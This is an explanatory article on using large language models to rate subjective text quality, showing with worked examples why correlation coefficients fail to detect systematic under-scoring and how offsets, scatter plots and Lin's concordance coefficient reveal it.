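# Large language models as raters of subjective quality: correlation with human annotators and systematic under-scoring

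## What does it mean for a language model to rate subjective quality?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM rater is an LLM prompted to give a piece of writing a numerical quality score, a job that used to need a human reader. Many researchers call the rater an "LLM judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

Such scores already affect AI development and education. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes LLMs that mark the output of other AI systems against written criteria in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training, so that a model learns to write what the rater marks highly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists this among the uses that need scores whose absolute values are reliable. *LLM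 Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that software for schools and universities increasingly uses LLMs to mark essays.

### From prompt to number

A prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate short explanations for informativeness and clarity. Their prompts contained the usual parts, in this order: a description of the task and the material, a definition of each dimension, a scale from 1 to 7 with a label at each end, one example with high scores and one with low scores, and the item to rate. The model returned two numbers and a sentence or two of reasons.

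A much shorter prompt, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), gives a line each to helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and requests a single whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reused the instructions that researchers had written for human raters, where these were still available, and added only a line about the form of the answer. This makes the comparison fairer because people and models work from nearly the same instructions.

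The score an LLM gives is partly random. An LLM writes one token (a small unit of text) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same text can therefore get a 5 on one call and a 6 on the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to score each of a large set of chatbot responses ten times. The share of scores that matched the most frequent score for that response ranged from 40–50% for the least consistent models to 70–80% for the most consistent.

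Researchers deal with this in two ways. Huang and colleagues called the model three times per item, in separate sessions, and averaged the scores. If the software exposes the probability of each score, a researcher can skip the random draw and compute a weighted mean, multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. If a model puts probability 0.2 on a score of 4, 0.5 on 5 and 0.3 on 6, the weighted mean is 0.8 + 2.5 + 1.8 = 5.1.

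A model's score for an item can be written as *h* + *b* + *e*, where *h* is the human score, *b* is a constant tendency to score high or low, and *e* is random error. Averaging *k* independent calls divides the variance of *e* by *k* but leaves *b* unchanged. Sunkavalli found this pattern in essay grading. One or two calls were enough to make a model's scores reproducible, but in most comparisons the averaged scores were still less accurate than a second trained human's.

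### Scoring and choosing

A rater can also compare texts. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise evaluation, where the model scores one text alone, from pairwise evaluation, where it picks the better of two, and listwise evaluation, where it ranks several. Huang and colleagues ran a pairwise version of their own task, in which the model saw two explanations and answered yes, no or neutral when asked whether the first was more informative.

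Comparing answers directly and scoring them separately have different weaknesses. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the two answers directly, but in 9% when it scored them separately. Scoring, however, can produce ties. In one test by Girrbach and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring on a 1–5 scale gave the preferred response a higher score 50.1% of the time; counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%.

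Under-scoring can arise only when a model gives scores, because a pairwise choice shows which of two texts is better, not whether either is good. Even with scores, it can go unnoticed. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had models score single texts from 1 to 5, took the higher score in each pair as the model's preference, and compared that preference with a human one. A model that scored every text a full point too low would do equally well on this test, as long as it did not run into the bottom of the scale.

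### Scales, dimensions and the missing answer key

Most studies collect ratings on a Likert scale, a set of ordered options, usually numbered 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, with descriptions for at least the lowest and highest. Strictly speaking, such a scale gives only an order, since nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Researchers still average the ratings, which assumes that the steps are equal.

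"Quality" is too vague to rate reliably, so studies commonly split it into dimensions and ask raters to score each one. Huang and colleagues define informativeness as how relevant an explanation's information is to understanding the reasoning behind a label, and clarity as how clearly the explanation expresses its ideas. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) used four dimensions for news summaries: coherence (whether the sentences fit together as a whole), consistency (whether the summary sticks to the facts of the article), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). Essay graders call a scheme like this an analytic rubric, and one that gives a single overall mark a holistic rubric.

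Ratings of subjective quality have no answer key. One item in the Huang study explains that a photograph of three hooded men facing a camera fits the statement that they are posing because people who face a camera are ready to pose. A careful reader could defend rating that explanation a 4 or a 6 for informativeness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when several ratings of the same item are reasonable, and they argue that such tasks are very common. Forcing raters to give one answer hides the fact that other answers are also reasonable. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, choosing a model by the usual method of comparing it with a single human label led to one that performed 34% worse than the model chosen when several ratings could count as acceptable.

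Subjective quality has no answer key, so researchers compare the model's scores with people's. The human score for an item is usually the mean of several raters' scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. They note that most studies treat human ratings as the benchmark even though human raters disagree with one another, so a poor match may be due to either the model or the human raters.

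Small choices in calculating the human reference score can change it. Rao and Callison-Burch round the raters' mean to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. On one set of learner essays, 46.8% of the means fell exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding those up raises the human reference by nearly a quarter of a level on average.

### Who the human raters are

Human ratings come mainly from crowd workers and trained raters. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers screen them mostly by their record on earlier tasks. Trained raters learn the scale first and often have to pass a test. For a multilingual database, *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes an entrance test in which candidates studied the guidelines and then had to rate 50 names correctly.

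Huang and colleagues first recruited crowd workers in the United States who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, but found their ratings too inconsistent to use. They then recruited graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and gave them a ten-question test with a pass mark of nine. Six of the eight candidates passed at first, and a seventh passed after more training. These seven rated 300 explanations, with three people rating each one, in 30 hours of work that cost $450. ChatGPT took two hours and cost $2, a difference that largely explains the appeal of LLM raters.

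The choice of raters can greatly change the reference scores. Fabbri and colleagues gave the same summaries and instructions to crowd workers and to three experts who had written academic work on summarization. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The crowd tended to score good summaries lower than the experts did, and bad ones higher. One clean, complete summary got 5.0 from the experts on all four dimensions, and between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd. Another, which repeated the same word three times in a row, got 1.7 for fluency from the experts and 2.8 from the crowd. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowd workers judge a text more by its form than by its content.

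Bavaresco and colleagues compared eleven models with human ratings on 20 datasets. For graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Researchers who claim that a model "rates like humans" therefore need to specify which humans they mean.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same item the same score. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical scores. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) reject it in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* because a finer scale makes identical scores harder to reach, and because a result of, say, 40% has no clear meaning without knowing how often raters would match by chance.

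They recommend Krippendorff's alpha. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement the raters actually show and *D*ₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. If raters always agree, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If their scores for one item differ as much as scores picked at random, alpha is 0, and the ratings carry no information about the items. Systematic disagreement can push it below 0. The measure works for any number of raters and copes with missing ratings.

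The crowd workers in the Huang study reached an alpha of 0.139, which means they disagreed about 86% as much as would be expected by chance. The trained students reached 0.721, which puts their disagreement at about 28% of the chance level. Hayes and Krippendorff describe an alpha of 0.76, from five people rating the tone of newspaper articles, as a modest degree of reliability.

A high alpha can occur without independent agreement. The experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study had an alpha of only 0.41 after their first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited the scores they had differed on most and could see what the others had given. ChatGPT's three scores per item in the Huang study had an alpha of 0.743, slightly above the students' figure, but this measures only the model's consistency with itself.

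### Same order, same numbers

A model can be compared with human raters on two separate questions, whether it puts texts in the same order as they do and whether it gives those texts the same scores. Correlation coefficients address the first question by measuring how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their levels. Five invented scores on a 1–7 scale show how much the answers to these two questions can differ.

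| Rater | Scores for five texts | Mean difference from humans | Correlation with humans | Alpha with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | – | – | – |
| Model X | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Model Y | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both models order the texts perfectly, and correlation cannot tell them apart. Alpha can, because it counts every difference in value as disagreement.

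Language models can correlate with human raters about equally well and still differ widely in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. On a set of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while those of the harshest and most lenient of eleven models differed by 15–33%. Eleven raters will spread further than two, but after allowing for that, Sunkavalli estimates that models vary 8 to 15 times as much as trained people.

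The offset is the model's mean score minus the human mean on the same items. An offset of −0.5 on a 1–7 scale means that the model scores half a point lower than people on average. Specialists in educational testing instead refer to a rater's severity, which is higher when the rater gives lower scores. Under-scoring is a negative offset that recurs across items and is too large or too regular to be explained by chance. In a scatter plot with human scores on the horizontal axis and model scores on the vertical, texts that the model scored lower than people did are below the line y = x.

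## What do Pearson and Spearman correlations show?

Researchers who compare LLM raters with people usually report Pearson's correlation coefficient (*r*), Spearman's rank correlation (ρ, or rho), or both. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points on a scatter plot of model scores against human scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rho measures how closely the model's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering. Both run from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line (for *r*) or that the two orderings are identical (for rho). A value of 0 means no linear trend or no shared ordering, and −1 means an exact falling line or a reversed ordering.

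### Calculating the two coefficients

Pearson's *r* is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. To get the covariance, take each text's distance from the human mean, multiply it by the same text's distance from the model's mean, and average the products. The result is positive if texts that people score above their average also tend to get above-average scores from the model. A standard deviation measures how widely one set of scores spreads around its own mean. With *x* for the human scores, *y* for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their means, the formula is

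*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. Tied scores share the average of the places they occupy, so two texts tied for second and third place both get 2.5. If there are no ties, the calculation shortens to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a text's two ranks and *n* is the number of texts.

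Suppose that people score five explanations 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for informativeness, and four models score the same five.

| Rater | Scores | Mean difference from humans | *r* | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 4, 3, 5, 7, 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | −1.6 | 0.96 | 1 |

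For Model B, both means are 5. The human scores differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model's scores differ from theirs by −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1. The products of these differences are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The squared differences add up to 10 for each rater, so *r* = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8. Model B's ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four of them differ from the human ranks by one, so Σ*d*² = 4 and rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

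Model D has a mean of 3.4. Its products add up to 14 and its squared distances to 21.2, which gives *r* = 14 / √(10 × 21.2), or about 0.96. The value is below 1 because Model D's scores for the best two explanations are three points apart, while its other neighbouring scores are one point apart, so the scores do not lie on a straight line. They are still in the right order, so rho is 1.

Model B has the lowest Pearson and Spearman correlations, yet its scores are closer to the human ones than Model D's, with an average error of 0.8 points per explanation compared with 1.6. Model C compresses the scale, scoring the weakest explanation a point too high and the strongest a point too low, but both of its coefficients are still perfect.

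### Why neither coefficient detects under-scoring

A few lines of algebra explain these results. Take any set of model scores *y* and change each one to *a* + *by*, where *a* is any number and *b* is positive. The mean becomes *a* + *b*ȳ. Each score's distance from the mean is then

(*a* + *by*) − (*a* + *b*ȳ) = *b*(*y* − ȳ)

The constant *a* has dropped out. The top of the formula for *r* is now *b* times as large, since every product contains one factor of *b*. The bottom is also *b* times as large, because it contains the square root of *b*². The two factors of *b* cancel, so *r* doesn't change.

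Setting *a* = −1 and *b* = 1 turns the human scores into Model A's, and *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.5 turns them into Model C's. A model could mark every text down by one point or by three, or use half the scale, and *r* would be the same. Rho is even less sensitive, since it stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the texts. As *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains, a rho of 1 means the model's ranking matches the reference ranking, even if the intervals between scores differ.

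In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), Llama 2, an open model from Meta, marked 1,783 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Its marks averaged 3.62, against 4.26 for the first human rater, and their correlation with that rater's marks was 0.59. Adding 0.64 to every Llama mark would close the gap in averages, and subtracting a full point would widen it, but neither would change the correlation.

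Under-scoring can lower both coefficients when scores reach the bottom of the scale. A model that scored our five explanations three points too low on a 1–7 scale, but could not go below 1, would give 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first two explanations would then be tied, and both coefficients would drop, but only to 0.97.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives a medical example of compression. Two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and a negligible systematic difference. In an altered version of the data, one rater overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, and the correlation was 0.94.

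Detecting an offset therefore requires a different statistic, such as the average signed difference, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports alongside both correlations.

### Outliers

Pearson's *r* gives most weight to texts far from the average, so one unusual text can dominate it. For example, if people give four good explanations 6, 6, 7 and 7, and a model gives them 6, 7, 6 and 7, the correlation is zero. If both then give a fifth, very bad explanation a 1, Pearson's *r* rises to 0.96, although the model is no better at telling the good explanations apart. Spearman's *rho* also starts at zero but rises only to 0.56, because it uses ranks, and the bad explanation ranks only one place below the rest.

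In larger samples, Spearman's rho resists a single outlier much better. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* starts with 100 observations of two unrelated variables, where Pearson's *r* happened to be 0.1, and adds one point at increasing distances from the rest. As the point moves away, *r* climbs but rho does not. However, many outliers inflate both coefficients.

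This can easily happen when researchers pool different kinds of text. Suppose one dataset contains four poor texts, which people score 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the model scores 2, 3, 2 and 3. Another contains the four good explanations above. Within each dataset the correlation is zero. Pooling all eight texts gives an *r* of 0.94 and a rho of 0.80, because the model scores the good set higher than the poor one. Separating good texts from poor ones may be useful, but the pooled correlations don't show whether the model can rank texts of similar quality. Calculating the correlation separately for each dataset avoids the problem.

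### Ties

LLM raters mostly return whole numbers, so on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 they give many texts the same score. If a model gives our five explanations 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, it never puts two in the wrong order, yet both *r* and rho are only 0.71 because it gives the same score to four explanations that people scored differently. The short formula for rho is inexact when there are ties and would give 0.75 here, so software uses the full calculation on averaged ranks. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLMs favour their own writing, uses this tie-corrected version because its ratings show only an order.

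If the model gives every text the same score, the standard deviation of its scores is zero and neither coefficient is defined. Some models come close to doing this. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to score 58 journal articles on a four-point scale, 30 times each. When it received the articles as PDF files, it answered 3 in 95.2% of the 1,740 calls. Only the other 4.8% of answers held any information about the order of the articles, which could be recovered by averaging each article's 30 scores. Llama's essay marks were also bunched together, though less severely. Its highest mark was 4 on a scale that goes up to 6, and its median was also 4, so at least half of the essays must have received a 4.

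Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, also breaks ties. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) had models rate the familiarity of 2,545 English words. Using this mean instead of the model's single answer raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings by up to 0.10 for GPT-4o mini and by about 0.30 for a small Llama model. Having fewer ties probably explains part of the increase.

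Decimal scores create a problem, though, because ranking treats even a tiny difference as a full step. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) points out that the difference between 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning, and also calculates both coefficients on scores rounded to whole numbers.

### Narrow ranges

Correlation also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In the earlier formula for a model's score, *h* + *b* + *e*, suppose that the random error *e* is unrelated to the human score *h*. The expected correlation is then

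*r* = *s*ₕ / √(*s*ₕ² + *s*ₑ²)

where *s*ₕ is the standard deviation of the human scores and *s*ₑ that of the error. The offset *b* does not appear at all. With errors of one point and human scores that spread by 1.5 points, *r* is 0.83. If the texts are more alike and the human scores spread by only 0.75 points, *r* falls to 0.60, although the model is exactly as accurate as before.

Huang and colleagues suspect this effect in their own data. Correlations were weaker for explanations of hateful posts, where many scores lay between 4 and 7 and were hard to tell apart. The articles that Langfeldt and colleagues used had a similar limitation, because academics had picked them as their best work.

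*Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports an extreme case. The device's blood oxygen readings correlated poorly with a reference instrument's, but the average difference was only 0.6 percentage points. Blood oxygen hardly varied among the people tested, so there was little variation to correlate.

Correlations from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which the correlation between models and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lower values came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several dimensions. Those tasks may well be harder, but some of the difference could also come from how much the texts varied in quality, since including a few very bad texts can raise *r*.

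### How precise is a correlation?

A correlation from a sample of texts estimates the correlation in a much larger collection. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.

Near 1 the sampling distribution of *r* is lopsided, since *r* has little room to rise and plenty to fall. The standard method, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced, first converts *r* to a quantity with a nearly symmetrical distribution:

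*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is approximately 1 / √(*n* − 3). The lowest Pearson correlation in the Huang study is about 0.64, and each of its datasets has 100 explanations. For these values, *z* = ½ ln(1.64 / 0.36) = 0.758, and the standard error is 1 / √97 = 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval for *z* from 0.559 to 0.957, which converts back to correlations from about 0.51 to 0.74.

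The same *r* on other numbers of texts gives these intervals:

| Number of texts | 95% interval for *r* = 0.64 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.58 to 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 to 0.68 |

Halving the width of a correlation's confidence interval takes about four times as many texts. With 25 texts, a researcher cannot tell a mediocre rater from a very good one.

Fisher's formula assumes that both sets of scores follow a roughly normal distribution, which ratings on a short scale often do not. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The researcher draws thousands of new samples from the rated texts, allowing the same text to appear more than once, recalculates the correlation each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Langfeldt and colleagues did this for their 58 articles and found the intervals too wide to show which model, or which form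 of input, was best. Both methods account for chance in which texts were sampled, but not for the changes in the correlation that a different prompt or different human raters could cause.

Researchers are especially tempted to use small samples when they split their data. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-speaking models, calculates Spearman correlations for each model and type of task rather than for each scoring criterion, because the samples for single criteria were so small that random changes in rank would have dominated the results.

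When human ratings are expensive, choosing carefully which texts people rate can improve the estimate of how well an LLM rater agrees with them. In *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), the LLM rater and several other models first score every text. The method then draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the rater correlates with the other models in each. People rate only the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the whole collection. Across 15 datasets and four measures of reliability, including Spearman's rho, this cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with choosing texts at random. The method assumes that a subset typical of how the rater agrees with other models is also typical of how it agrees with people.

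### What a small p-value means

Many papers report a p-value with each correlation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the true correlation is not zero, but it does not show that the correlation is high.

With enough texts, even a tiny correlation has a small p-value. On 100 texts, any *r* above about 0.20 gives p < 0.05. On the 1,783 essays in Kundu and Barbosa's study, an *r* of 0.05 would be enough. ChatGPT's marks for those essays had a correlation of 0.23 with the first human rater's (p < 0.001). A straight-line relationship between the two sets of marks accounts for *r*², or about 5%, of the variation in either set.

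*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations between model and human ratings ranging from 0.25 to 0.75 on different dimensions of text quality. Both extremes are significant at p < 0.001, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation, while 0.75 accounts for about 56%.

In *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, Akoglu (2018) rightly warns doctors against confusing significance with strength, using two correlations of 0.64 and 0.31 that have the same p-value. But Akoglu then wrongly takes the p-value as assurance that the weaker correlation really is weak 99.99% of the time. The confidence interval, not the p-value, shows how weak or strong the true correlation might be.

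A correlation above zero is also very easy to achieve. A model that could only distinguish fluent English from gibberish would achieve one on most datasets. How high the correlation needs to be depends partly on how reliable the human scores are.

### When *r* and rho differ

Conde and colleagues recommend calculating both coefficients. The two are usually close, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the scatter plot.

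If *r* is clearly higher than rho, the correlation probably depends on texts at one or both ends of the scale. For example, the four good explanations and one terrible one had an *r* of 0.96 and a rho of 0.56. The model can identify the extremes but is less reliable in the middle, where most of the texts may be. In the Huang study, Pearson correlations ranged from 0.636 to 0.888 and Spearman correlations from 0.502 to 0.849. Most of the explanations in that study got high scores, so a few poor ones that ChatGPT also scored low could explain the difference.

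If rho is higher than *r*, there are two likely explanations. The model may order most texts well but misjudge a few at the extremes, as Conde and colleagues suggest. Or the relationship may be curved, as with Model D, which reserves high scores for the best explanation. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* shows a curve on which one variable always rises with the other, so rho is 1 but *r* is only 0.78.

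The choice between them also depends on what the scores are for. Langfeldt and colleagues use Spearman's rho as their main measure because a university department would mostly use the scores to rank articles and select the best. Pearson's *r* is more relevant if the distances between scores matter, for example when a developer averages them to compare two systems. But then the level of the scores may matter too, which *r* does not measure.

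### "Strong" and "moderate" correlations

Papers often describe a correlation as weak, moderate or strong, but there is no agreed scale for these words. Akoglu compares three published schemes: one from a psychology textbook by Dancey and Reidy, one from the political science department at Quinnipiac University, and one by Chan for medical researchers. Kundu and Barbosa use a fourth.

| Scheme | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
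|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancey and Reidy | weak | moderate | moderate | strong |
| Quinnipiac University | moderate | strong | strong | very strong |
| Chan | fair | fair | moderate | moderate |
| Kundu and Barbosa | weak | moderate | strong | strong |

Two medical papers disagree about how to label the strength of a correlation and whether a standard exists for doing so. *Convergent validity of 12-item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0)* calls correlations from 0.40 to 0.69 strong. It says that no thresholds are commonly recommended, and repeats its analysis with Dancey and Reidy's labels. *Clinical Evaluation in Parkinson's Disease* calls the same range moderate and describes its cut-offs as commonly accepted.

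Huang and colleagues describe the correlations between ChatGPT's ratings and those of their trained students as strong. All of the correlations are strong under Quinnipiac's scheme, but the lowest Pearson value, 0.636, is moderate under Dancey and Reidy's, and the lowest Spearman value, 0.502, is only fair under Chan's.

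## How is a scatter plot read against the line y = x?

A scatter plot shows differences in score level that correlation coefficients don't measure. Each text is a point, with its human score on the horizontal axis and the model's score on the vertical. The two scores are equal along the line y = x, so a point's vertical distance from the line is the model's error on that text. If people score a text 5 and the model scores it 4, the point lies one unit below the line.

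### Reading the plot

If the points form a band below the line and parallel to it, the model scores every text lower than people do by roughly the same amount, and this offset is the band's vertical distance from the line. A cloud that starts above the line on the left and ends below it on the right suggests compression, with the model scoring weak texts too high and strong texts too low. Wide scatter on both sides of the line means that the model and the people disagree about individual texts, even if their averages match. Real plots usually show a mix of these patterns.

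Each model's plot has five points, one for each explanation from the previous section, which people scored 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Model A's points are all one unit below the line. Model B's first and fourth points are one unit above the line, its second and fifth are one unit below, and its third is on it. Model C's points form a straight row that rises half as steeply as the line and crosses it at 5. Model D's first four points are two units below the line, and its fifth is on it.

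| Model | Offset | Mean absolute error | Slope of fitted line | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | −1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.64 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance from the line, ignoring direction:

MAE = Σ|*y* − *x*| / *n*

The offset is the average of the same errors with their plus and minus signs kept. If all the errors go in one direction, as with Models A and D, the offset is equal in size to the mean absolute error. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the offset but not in the mean absolute error, so Models B and C have an offset of zero but still miss by 0.8 and 0.6 points on average.

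### The fitted line

Plotting software often adds a regression line, the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. People easily mistake it for y = x, but its position depends on the data. Points close to the regression line show a high correlation, but they show agreement only if they are also close to y = x. Model A's five points all lie exactly on its regression line, y = x − 1, so they are perfectly correlated but lie one unit below y = x.

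The slope of the fitted line is

slope = *r* × *s*ᵧ / *s*ₓ

where *s*ᵧ and *s*ₓ are the standard deviations of the model's and the human scores. A slope below 1 can therefore come from a narrower range of model scores, from a correlation below 1, or from both. Model C's slope is 0.5 because its scores spread half as widely as the human ones. Model B's is 0.8 although its scores spread exactly as widely, because its correlation is 0.8. With the axes exchanged, Model B's slope is still 0.8, so each rater would seem to compress the other's scores. This is a case of regression to the mean, and comparing the two standard deviations is a simple way to tell it from real compression.

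Some researchers test whether the fitted line differs significantly from y = x, which has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. R-bloggers' *Concordance Correlation Coefficient* explains why this works badly. If the points barely scatter, even a tiny offset is statistically significant, so the test rejects nearly perfect agreement. More scatter makes the test less likely to reject, so a very erratic model can pass.

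### Plots that mislead

A reader should first check which rater is on which axis. If the human scores are on the vertical axis, Model A's points lie above the line, and a hurried reader could mistake a harsh model for a lenient one.

Many plotting programs fit each axis to its own data. Model A's horizontal axis would then run from 3 to 7 and its vertical axis from 2 to 6, so its points would go from corner to corner as if the agreement were perfect. Model C's plot would look the same. To show the difference between the scores, both axes need to cover the full scale, and the plot needs to include the line y = x.

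Whole-number scores cause points to overlap. A 1–7 scale has only 49 possible positions, so a plot of several hundred texts can look like a few dozen dots. Suppose people and a model both give 94 texts a 6, and the model scores six other texts one point too low, each at a different place on the scale. The plot shows seven dots, six of them below the line, but the offset across all 100 texts is only −0.06. Researchers can make the overlap visible by sizing each dot in proportion to the number of texts it represents, or by shifting each point by a small random amount, called jittering. Jittering also moves points off the line, so researchers need to calculate the offset from the original scores.

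A mean of several human ratings may be a fraction, while the model's score is a whole number, as Unell and colleagues note. With three human raters, many means end in a third or two thirds. Even a model that always gave the nearest whole number would miss these by a third of a point, and its mean absolute error would be 0.22 if whole numbers, thirds and two thirds were equally common. Some researchers plot one point per AI system, averaged over many texts. This averaging cancels most of the random scatter but not the offset, so the points can lie close to a line even when the scores for single texts are unreliable.

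Errors can go only one way at the ends of the scale, since no point can lie above the line at a human score of 7 or below it at a human score of 1. A model with no tendency to score high or low might have an error of −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. On texts that people score 7, it would have to give a 7 in place of an 8, so its average error there would be −0.33. If half of the texts in a study have a human score of 7 and the rest lie well inside the scale, this alone gives an offset of about −0.17. At the bottom of the scale, the limit makes a severe model look less severe. If a model usually scores two points too low, it can score a text only one point too low when people give that text a 2. An offset in the middle of the scale is therefore better evidence of severity than one among the very best texts.

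### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lawrence Lin proposed a single number for how closely points follow y = x. *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) describes it as a correlation between readings that fall on the 45-degree line through the origin. The formula is

*ρ*c = 2*s*ₓᵧ / [*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance. The top and the first two terms at the bottom measure how well the scores move together and whether they spread equally. The last term is the square of the offset, which Pearson's *r* leaves out. The coefficient is 1 only if every pair of scores is identical.

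The human scores have a variance *s*ₓ² of 10 / 5 = 2. Model A has the same variance, a covariance of 2 and an offset of −1, so its concordance is 4 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.8. Model B has a covariance of 1.6 and no offset, giving 3.2 / (2 + 2) = 0.8. Model C has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 0.5, giving 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Model D's concordance is 5.6 / (2 + 4.24 + 2.56), or about 0.64.

Three different faults thus produce the same coefficient. To separate them, it helps to start from the average squared difference between the two sets of scores. NCSS's *Lins Concordance Correlation Coefficient* breaks this down into means, variances and correlation, and its expression can be rearranged as

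mean squared difference = (ȳ − x̄)² + (*s*ᵧ − *s*ₓ)² + 2(1 − *r*)*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ

The three terms measure offset, difference in spread and scatter.

| Model | From offset | From spread | From scatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2.56 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 3.2 |

Model A only scores too low, Model B only misorders texts, and Model C only compresses the range of scores. Most of Model D's error comes from a constant offset. The concordance coefficient compares each model's total mean squared difference with the value expected if the same scores were paired at random, which is 5 for Model A, 4 for Model B and 2.5 for Model C. For these three models, the actual difference is a fifth of the expected value, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

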